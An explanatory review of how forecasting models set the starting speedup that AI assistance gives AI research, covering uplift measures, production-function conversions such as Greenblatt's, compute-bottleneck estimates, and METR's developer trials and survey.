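# How forecasting models set the starting speedup from AI-assisted AI research

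## What the starting speedup is and why forecasts need one

Companies that develop AI use their own systems to write code for experiments, find faults in training runs and sometimes propose what to try next. If this help speeds up the research, better systems arrive sooner and then give more help. Many models that forecast AI progress are built around this feedback loop. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an early form of the loop inside the company, where staff hand a growing share of AI development to Claude and work faster as a result. Anthropic does not think the loop has closed, which would take an AI system able to design and develop its own successor without people.

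A model of the loop needs a starting value, which is how much AI is speeding up research on the first day of the forecast. A value of 1x means AI has no effect, and 2x means research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. The usual word for the factor by which AI assistance raises output is "uplift", but it covers several quantities that can differ a lot for the same people in the same week. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Three months later Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, argued from Anthropic's code output that its researchers had probably more than doubled their output. (Others at METR disagree.) Kwa sees no contradiction, because a company's overall progress depends on its computers as well as on its researchers' output.

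A starting value means little unless the forecaster says what AI is speeding up. Readers also need to know how the forecaster arrived at the value, what evidence supports it, and how much a different value would change the forecast.

### The inputs to AI progress

Researchers and engineers supply labor. Computing power, or "compute", goes partly into experiments and partly into the large training runs that produce the finished models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the papers behind the scenario AI 2027, describes a typical month at a leading company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team first tries its ideas in tiny runs to find the bugs, then runs larger tests of the ones that worked. The few ideas that keep working go into the big run.

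AI assistance affects this process mainly through labor. It can turn a day of coding into minutes, but it adds no chips. An experiment that needs three days of computing still needs most of that time.

The research produces software in a broad sense, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn compute into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because its feedback loop is faster. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

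Several models combine bigger training runs and better software into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute, and its new methods need a third as much compute to reach a given ability, effective compute grows thirtyfold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, uses effective compute to describe the best AI system at any date.

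"More efficient" means reaching equal ability with less compute, so this measure has the weakness that its result may depend on which test of ability is chosen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, made this point in August 2026, when it began to show its forecasts by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project also increasingly doubts that one number for training compute is enough to determine how capable a model will be.

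### One team, several kinds of uplift

Take a team of ten researchers. Each works an eight-hour day, four hours on code and four on analysis, meaning everything from choosing experiments to writing up results. Before AI, a piece of code and a piece of analysis each take an hour, so each person finishes four of both. Then an AI assistant arrives that halves the time for code and does nothing for analysis. Everyone goes on splitting the day evenly and now finishes eight pieces of code and four of analysis. (The numbers are from an example by METR (2026) about a single engineer.)

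Coding uplift, the uplift on software work alone, is 2x. The other measures come out lower.

With AI, the team could do the work it used to do in a day in six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. The work it now does in a day, eight pieces of code and four of analysis, would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 1.5x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this second measure "current work acceleration", meaning how much slower the company would have been if it had done all of last week's work without AI.

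A forecaster wants the gain in value, which neither figure measures exactly. The first leaves out what the team gains by shifting toward work that AI has made faster. The second counts that extra work at the time it would have taken without AI, although the team might never have done it if it took that long. METR shows that the true gain lies between the two, provided that people divide their time well and judge correctly how much AI helps them. When they misjudge, the order can reverse. In METR's illustration, value equals the square root of code times analysis, so a person's daily value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(8 × 4) ≈ 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

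In this simple case, 1.41x is also the serial labor speedup, the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster to match staff with AI. Ten people who did everything 1.41 times as fast would each finish 5.66 pieces of code and 5.66 of analysis, for which the formula gives the same 5.66. Redwood Research describes a company choosing between keeping its AI and giving it up but having employees who fit X hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The serial labor speedup is the X at which the company would find the two options equally good.

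The measures drift apart as AI gets better at code. METR's second example has a piece of code that used to take five hours and now takes one:

| Measure | Coding 2x faster | Coding 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 2x | 5x |
| Speedup on the tasks the team did before AI | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Serial labor speedup (gain in value) | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Speedup on the tasks the team does now | 1.5x | 3x |

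METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's example from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. This might take weeks by hand, so it adds a great deal to the speedup on current tasks but little to anything a forecaster cares about.

The parallel labor speedup is the factor by which the number of staff without AI would have to grow to match the current staff with AI. Matching the ten people with their assistant would take more than the fourteen that simple counting suggests, because people have to coordinate and some steps in research cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because improvements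 have to go through several rounds of design and testing. A parallel labor speedup of 2x therefore speeds up research less than a serial one of 2x, and a forecaster who confuses them will start the loop too fast or too slow.

Staff also differ in ability, which neither measure shows separately. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* changes ability, working time and workforce size together. Its imaginary AutomatedCorp has 50 times the working time and 50 times the workforce of a normal company, and employs only world-class people. AI that automates research may well change all three, but by very different amounts.

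### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the output

Companies most readily quote the share of work that AI does, usually the share of code. A quick calculation from that share would make people ten times as productive if AI writes 90% of the code, because they write only the remaining tenth.

Suppose the ten researchers used to write 1,000 lines a week. They still write 1,000, and their assistant adds 9,000 lines of charts, dashboards and single-use scripts. AI now writes 90% of the code, but if the additions are worth little, the team's useful output has barely changed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, makes this argument and guesses that a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader objected that code has to pass review before it enters a company's shared codebase, so a small gain would imply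 that standards had collapsed. That is a fair objection if the extra code is worthless, but a weaker one if the code works well and few people needed it.

The share also depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research estimated that AI was then writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including throwaway scripts. Nobody can reliably convert either share into a speedup.

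Even if every line were as valuable as before, code is only half of this team's work. If an assistant made coding instantaneous, the team would still have four hours of analysis to do, so it could finish its old tasks at most twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic already faces this limit, since people there now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

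Kokotajlo and Lifland think people push this argument too far. The 2x limit holds for a fixed list of tasks, but a team can change its list. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of everyone's time, that half goes no faster, yet the team could still more than double its progress by running much better experiments. The table shows a milder case. With coding five times faster, the team's old tasks go 1.67 times as fast, but the value of its work rises by 2.24x, above the 2x limit, because the team has shifted toward code. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how far a real research team can make such shifts.

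### From faster people to faster progress

All of these measures concern people and their work. The feedback loop needs to know how much faster AI itself improves.

The software progress speedup is how much faster algorithms and training methods improve because of AI assistance. AI 2027 calls it the AI research progress multiplier, and Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without any post-2024 AI that would equal one week with it. The comparison holds compute nearly fixed, so gains from larger training runs do not count. In the case without AI, researchers may still study AI systems in experiments and use them to generate training data, but not to design, prioritize or carry out the research.

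This speedup can be much smaller than the speedup in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider AI that makes coding about a hundred times faster and expect research to speed up much less, because people would still spend time waiting for experiments to run, discussing the results and deciding what to do next.

The overall progress speedup counts everything that makes AI more capable, including larger training runs. Those runs grow with spending and chip supply, which AI assistance hardly affects in the short term, so the overall speedup is normally smaller than the speedup in algorithmic progress alone. A forecaster who enters a staff survey's answer about personal productivity as the overall speedup misses two downward adjustments, one from personal productivity to algorithmic progress and another from algorithmic progress to overall progress.

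### Starting today or at a milestone

Some models start from the present. METR's simpler model begins with the share of AI research tasks that AI can already do, and the AI Futures Project's current model takes today's coding uplift as an input. Other models start at a future event and assume a speedup for that moment. *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, starts when a "superhuman coder" arrives. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

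The AI Futures Project now uses the Automated Coder, a milestone it considers similar but somewhat weaker. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both definitions cover only coding, so people may still be choosing the experiments when either system arrives.

Forecasters can check a speedup value for today's AI against trials, surveys and records of work, but a value for a future milestone is itself a forecast. The definition of the superhuman coder, for example, specifies how fast it codes, but forecasters had to judge how much it would speed up research as a whole before any such system existed.

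When a forecast starts from the present, the observed pace of progress already includes AI's contribution. Suppose software improves by six units a year. Without AI, researchers would manage five units if the software progress speedup is 1.2x, or three if it is 2x. A forecaster who treats the observed six as the unaided pace and then multiplies it by a speedup counts AI's help twice. The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model, which had treated the current pace as what people alone would achieve. This did little harm while AI contributed almost nothing, but it would increasingly have made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the forecast. The August 2026 version drops the assumption.

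## Converting faster work into faster AI progress

The ten researchers' serial labor speedup of 1.41x raises the pace of AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Forecasters estimate this smaller factor with a production function, a formula from economics that calculates output from the amounts of inputs. Here the inputs are research labor and the compute for experiments, and the output is the pace at which AI software improves.

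### Two formulas for research output

The Cobb-Douglas function raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

software progress = labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

Every quantity is relative to research without AI, so each starts at 1. The exponent a sets how much labor counts. At a = 0.5, quadrupling labor doubles the pace of progress, and so does quadrupling compute. Quadrupling both quadruples the pace, because the exponents add up to 1. (METR's formula for the value of an engineer's day, the square root of code times analysis, is also a Cobb-Douglas function.)

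Under Cobb-Douglas, a shortage of one input never becomes a hard limit. A company with a single chip could reach any pace it liked by adding enough researchers. The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", lets a forecaster build in a limit:

software progress = [a × labor^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. It is above 0 for substitutes, where more of one makes up for less of the other, and below 0 for complements, where more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Kwa gives butter and margarine as an example of substitutes, and left and right shoes as an example of complements. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution σ instead, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so σ is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

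If labor and compute are complements, adding labor while compute stays fixed can raise the pace only so far. With a = 0.5, even unlimited labor can raise it at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2, and at most twofold when ρ is −1.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a short conversion from the serial labor speedup to overall progress. Its starting point is that if everyone at a company worked X times as fast, and the company also had X times the compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. (This is the pace at one moment, before ideas get harder to find.) The exponents must then add up to 1, and Greenblatt's guess at how they divide is:

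software progress speedup = (serial labor speedup)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

AI assistance adds no chips, so the compute term stays at 1 when the question is how much AI is helping. Greenblatt then attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to larger training runs, which the assistance leaves as they were:

overall progress speedup = 2/3 × software progress speedup + 1/3

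A figure from Anthropic's survey of its staff can be read as a serial labor speedup of 4x. Four to the power 0.55 is about 2.14, so software would improve a little more than twice as fast. Overall AI progress would speed up by two thirds of 2.14 plus one third, or 1.76x. (Greenblatt rounds the two results to 2.15x and 1.75x.) But Greenblatt thought a true 4x very unlikely, and guessed about 1.55x with low confidence. That gives 1.27x for software and 1.18x overall.

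The exponent of 0.55 is also a guess, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labor exponent | 1.55x labor: software | 1.55x labor: overall | 4x labor: software | 4x labor: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.14x | 1.09x | 1.52x | 1.34x |
| 0.55 | 1.27x | 1.18x | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 0.7 | 1.36x | 1.24x | 2.64x | 2.09x |

The overall results for 1.55x differ more than they seem to, because the feedback loop depends on the gain, and a 24% gain is more than twice a 9% gain. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly on how much AI helps researchers and still start their models with very different amounts of acceleration.

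Software's two-thirds share is also uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that software and compute have contributed equally. With an equal split, 4x labor gives an overall speedup of 1.57x instead of 1.76x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.46, with a range from 0.31 to 0.71, for software's share of growth in the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

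The formula also requires software's share of progress as it would be without AI. Using a share that already includes AI's help overstates AI's effect, a problem related to the double counting that the AI Futures Project found in its own model. If a company already had the 4x labor speedup, and software made up two thirds of its progress with that help, AI's overall effect would be only about 1.55x. The difference hardly matters for small speedups.

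### From more people to faster people

Greenblatt's formula takes a serial speedup, but some forecasters estimate a parallel one, meaning how many extra staff the AI is equivalent to. Extra staff help less than a proportional increase in speed, so the parallel figure must be reduced first, usually by applying another exponent. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project announced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), takes the square root. At the start of 2026, the project's central estimate was that AI assistance was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers, and the square root of 1.8 is about 1.34. This estimate covers only coding, so putting 1.34x into Greenblatt's formula as if it applied to all of a researcher's work would overstate the result.

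Kwa has argued for a much smaller exponent, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which would turn 1.8x into between 1.06x and 1.19x. The gap between Kwa and the AI Futures Project is smaller than it looks because their exponents cover different steps. In the simpler model that Kwa built for METR, a single exponent converts the number of workers into research output. The AI Futures Model's square root only converts more workers into faster workers, and the effect of limited compute is applied afterwards. Taking the square root and then applying Greenblatt's 0.55 amounts to one exponent of 0.275, which is inside Kwa's range. A forecaster who replaced the square root with Kwa's exponent and still applied 0.55 would discount labor twice.

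Companies' budgets offer a rough check on these numbers. Whitfill, an economist who has tried to measure the role of compute, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI divided its money well, the last dollar spent on staff bought as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the exponents then equal the shares of spending, 0.41 for labor and 0.59 for compute. But spending more on salaries adds people rather than making each person faster. If research speed grows with the square root of headcount, the same budget implies an exponent of about 0.58 on serial labor, close to Greenblatt's guess. That estimate relies on one company's spending in one year and on the square-root assumption. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a compute exponent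 of about two thirds, which leaves a third for labor. It also proposes experiments with randomized compute budgets, which would provide much better evidence than anyone has now.

### How far compute holds research back

Cobb-Douglas puts no ceiling on how much faster work can speed up progress, but many people think AI research has one. They argue that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which training method works best, and experiments need chips. AI might help researchers learn more from each experiment, but once experiments are as well designed as they can be, extra thinking adds little. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one also takes more experiments than the last.

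Epoch AI quantified this using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates that with this value, and with labor and compute weighted equally, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2x to about 100x.

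Davidson thinks these estimates overstate the compute bottleneck. They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, and forecasters apply them to changes of many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them more capable. In a small survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that is anywhere near right, it is hard to believe that unlimited superintelligence could speed up progress by only six times. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. Forethought's estimate of ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

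In the discussion under the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt argued that compute and researchers are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in thirteen years, while the number of people at the frontier had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should be nearly worthless at the margin by now, yet companies still compete for both. Greenblatt also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but staffed by aliens who think ten times slower and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median. That company would presumably make much slower progress, and it would be odd if better researchers helped a great deal up to exactly the level of today's staff and then stopped helping.

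Davidson found this persuasive against a model with raw compute as the input, but less so against a version that counts "near-frontier" experiments, those using perhaps 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Training runs have grown along with companies' supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can afford has not exploded. It may even have shrunk. The historical argument then loses most of its force, though the slow aliens remain awkward. (Davidson's own note had already remarked that if near-frontier experiments were the real limit, their growing scarcity should have slowed progress over the past decade.)

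Another commenter objected that the ratio of compute to labor proves little by itself, since compute has become much cheaper relative to wages and companies would buy more of it in almost any case. How strongly they respond to the price is more informative. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that response for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With raw compute as the input, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements. If labor and experiments are perfect complements, adding labor without adding near-frontier experiments would produce no progress.

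So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one per company per year, and wages partly guessed from job postings. The worst gap is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu applied a reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024 to every company in every year. This means they assume that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong. That estimate is weak evidence for a hard bottleneck, and the estimate of 2.58 is not strong evidence against one. Whitfill has also said that the elasticity could change over time, in which case progress might accelerate sharply for a while and then die down.

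AI researchers don't agree either. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, some interviewees expected only small gains from catching bugs, stopping failed runs early and making every experiment as informative as the best ones, while others thought the gains could be very large. Small experiments mostly take coding time, which AI can cut. But some algorithms work only at large scale, so small experiments can't replace all the big ones. In October 2026 Tadepalli still found estimates ranging from perfect complements to substitutes.

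This dispute matters little for the starting value. If we keep Greenblatt's weights but replace Cobb-Douglas with a CES function at the manufacturing value of −0.4, a 1.55x serial labor speedup speeds up software by 1.26x instead of 1.27x, and a 4x labor speedup does so by 1.95x instead of 2.14x. Moving the labor exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 has a far bigger effect. A speedup ceiling of 6x or 30x slows research long before the speedup reaches it, but not by much while the speedup is still below 2x. The starting value would change greatly only if the inputs were close to perfect complements.

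The AI Futures Model uses a mildly complementary ρ of about −0.15, because its builders found it implausible that infinite compute could produce infinite progress with a fixed staff. Kwa's model for METR uses a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa finds that result less absurd, and expects the ratio of effective labor to compute to change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the forecast, too little for the choice of function to affect the results much.

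### What it would take to double overall progress

Anthropic uses a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. In Greenblatt's conversion, reaching it requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast, since two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. That takes a serial labor speedup of about 5.3x. The required speedup would be 3.7x with a labor exponent of 0.7 and 21x with an exponent of 0.3.

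Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8x. Fairly small changes to Greenblatt's own assumptions give similar figures. An equal split between software and training compute raises the requirement from 5.3x to 7.4x, and a ρ of −0.4 raises it to 7.7x. With a ρ of −1, the doubling is impossible because even unlimited labor would speed up software by only 2.2x.

Kwa gives a lower figure, about 3.5x, using the same exponent of 0.55, but this is the researcher uplift needed to double software progress alone. Overall AI progress also comes from larger training runs, so the same uplift would speed it up by only 1.67x. Kwa's estimate from code output is a researcher uplift of 2.83x, which would speed up software progress by 1.77x and, with the same correction, overall progress by about 1.5x.

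Anthropic's own estimate of the required uplift appears to be far higher. In April 2026, the company said that a doubling of progress would need roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If the observed uplift was the 4x from its staff survey, and that figure referred to serial labor, the requirement would be about 40x. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share, this implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, below even the low end of Greenblatt's range. With an exponent of 0.55, a 40x speedup would make overall progress more than five times as fast, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to about 30x. Greenblatt suggests that the discrepancy arises because the survey figure mostly reflects staff's general impression and doesn't correspond to any particular kind of uplift.

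## METR's trials and survey of developers

Greenblatt's 1.55x for the serial labor speedup was a guess. Researchers can measure such a number directly by randomly assigning real tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the times. METR has done this twice with open-source developers. It has also run a different kind of trial and asked several hundred people to estimate their own uplift. The results range from a slowdown to a tripling. AI improved a great deal between the earliest and latest studies, and the studies also measured different things.

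### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers using the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The developers knew their software very well, having on average worked on the same project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

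Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then put each task in one of two groups. For tasks in the first group, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For tasks in the second group, they had to work without generative AI.

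METR had the developers list their tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate most other measures of output. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and changes submitted, but an assistant can write longer code that does the same job, and a developer can split one change into several. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work on tasks with AI, so anyone counting lines would have reported a large gain.

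In fact, AI slowed the developers down. Across 246 tasks, those with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR often rounds the figure to 20%. This is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, and METR corrected for this using the developers' predictions.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects, and how much the developers already knew, which left AI little to add. They thought the same tools might well speed people up on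 a new project or in unfamiliar code.

The trial's result is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, at a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025, in the middle of the trial.

### Believing in a speedup that wasn't there

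The trial also found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and this result has held up better than the measured slowdown. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25x. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to outside experts, whose predictions were further off. On average, the 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%, an uplift of about 1.6x in both cases.

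The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Since they could ignore the AI whenever they liked, access to it should hardly have slowed them down if they had known when it helped. Their over-optimism is therefore one of the five explanations for the slowdown. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, or knowingly given up some speed for ease. METR found no clear evidence either way. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told IBM's newsletter, in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the work does not fully explain the gap.

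This is a problem for forecasters because much of the evidence about AI's effect on research consists of people estimating their own speedup. The developers believed their speedup was 1.25x, about one and a half times the measured 0.84x. That ratio comes from 16 people using tools that are now obsolete, so it would be rash to divide every later self-report by 1.5. But METR knows of no other study that has compared believed and measured speedups for the same people doing the same work.

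### The follow-up trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and gave reasons not to trust them. The 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original trial, and earned $50 an hour.

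| Group | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Forecasters take a range of 1.04x to 1.2x from the two later rows. The endpoints are the rows' central estimates, so the range does not show the trial's margin of error. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and the one for returning developers extends to 1.61x.

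More seriously, the trial was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. By late 2025 many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task with little supervision, and disliked working without them. More developers refused to join a study that would take AI away for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The cut in pay probably made this worse.

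For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 9.6 hours each and halves the time for the other four. The true uplift is 100 hours divided by 77.6, or 1.29x. If the developer submits only the first six, METR measures 1.04x.

METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound. It also thinks that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimate could be. A blogger writing as TFD (2026) tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. In METR's published data, AI cut time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and by an estimated 25% for the developer whom it helped most. TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing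 and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. That gives a time saving of 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x. These assumptions lean toward a high answer, but the true speedup could still be higher, because the submitted tasks don't show how much AI would have helped with the ones developers kept back. If AI cut one of those tasks from twenty hours to two, for example, the saving would be far larger than any TFD assumed.

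Developers with agents also often worked on something else while they waited, and then could not say how long the original task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some had also begun to choose different kinds of work, possibly including Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them easy. This makes the trial's figure a slightly less secure "lower bound". It probably understates the speedup in time, and less certainly the gain in value.

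METR still believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states this more firmly than the intervals alone would justify, apparently because of what METR knows about the missing tasks. METR calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

### A trial in which everyone has AI

If people won't work without AI, a trial can give everyone AI and compare different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave every participant the same task and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained AI model by training it a little more. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

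METR set the task, so participants could not hold back their favorite tasks. The task is also closer to AI research than most open-source work. But the design gives only the ratio between the uplift from Fable 5 and the uplift from Opus 4.6, and a starting value needs a comparison with no AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2x on this task, Fable 5 would give about 2.2x, and if Opus 4.6 gave 1.5x, Fable 5 would give about 2.7x. Either figure would apply only to a single task with a score that the AI can check for itself. Kinniment and colleagues found that recent models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks roughly like this one, so the ratio for a researcher's whole week is probably lower.

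### The survey of spring 2026

Between the two later trials, from February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. It published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, who were the largest group, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

METR suspected that people who are asked about productivity usually think about speed, meaning how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. It wanted to know about value, so it asked respondents three questions. One was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, identical except for having no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The months question roughly measures a serial labor speedup,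 and the copies question roughly measures a parallel one.

The median answers to the value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. The median answer about speed was 3x.

METR expected Cadillac tasks to push survey answers on speed above those on value, and was surprised that the gap between the two medians wasn't larger. In its example, an academic spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 90% of the week, the speedup on current tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, with little gain in value.

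The difference substantially changes a forecast. If we treat the answers as serial labor speedups and apply Greenblatt's conversion, 1.4x multiplies the overall pace of AI progress by 1.14, 2x by 1.31, and the speed answer of 3x by 1.55. The follow-up trial's range of 1.04x to 1.2x would give only 1.01 to 1.07, even if we assume that AI helps with the rest of a researcher's work as much as with code.

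METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. So the reported gain from AI more than tripled in one year, from 0.3 to 1.0, and respondents expected it to grow by only half in the next. The first increase depends on respondents' memories of 2025, though. In the spring of that year, the developers in METR's first trial also expected an uplift of about 1.3x, but METR measured a slowdown. Those developers were different people doing different work, but the survey respondents may also have been wrong about how much AI helped them in 2025, even if they accurately remember what they believed then.

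There are also several reasons to doubt the size of the answers for 2026. Respondents did not seem to distinguish carefully between the value questions. The copies question was about parallel work, so its answers should have been larger than those to the months question, but METR saw no clear sign of this. Answers to the fraction question should have matched those to the months question but did not. METR's own staff, who are familiar with the gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly toward thinking its staff were closer to the truth, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

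The true figure could still be near 2x. METR considers averages that high plausible, though it suspects that people would have given lower answers if they had thought for longer. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR puts little weight on this because Claude estimated the salaries and because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

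### From open-source developers to AI companies

A forecast needs an estimate of the uplift for a few thousand people at the leading AI companies. METR's participants differ from them in some ways that would make the participants' uplift higher and others that would make it lower.

Researchers at AI companies use AI far more heavily than the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who mostly had a subscription to a code editor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. AI companies also have models they have not yet released. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, so both differences suggest a higher uplift than METR measured.

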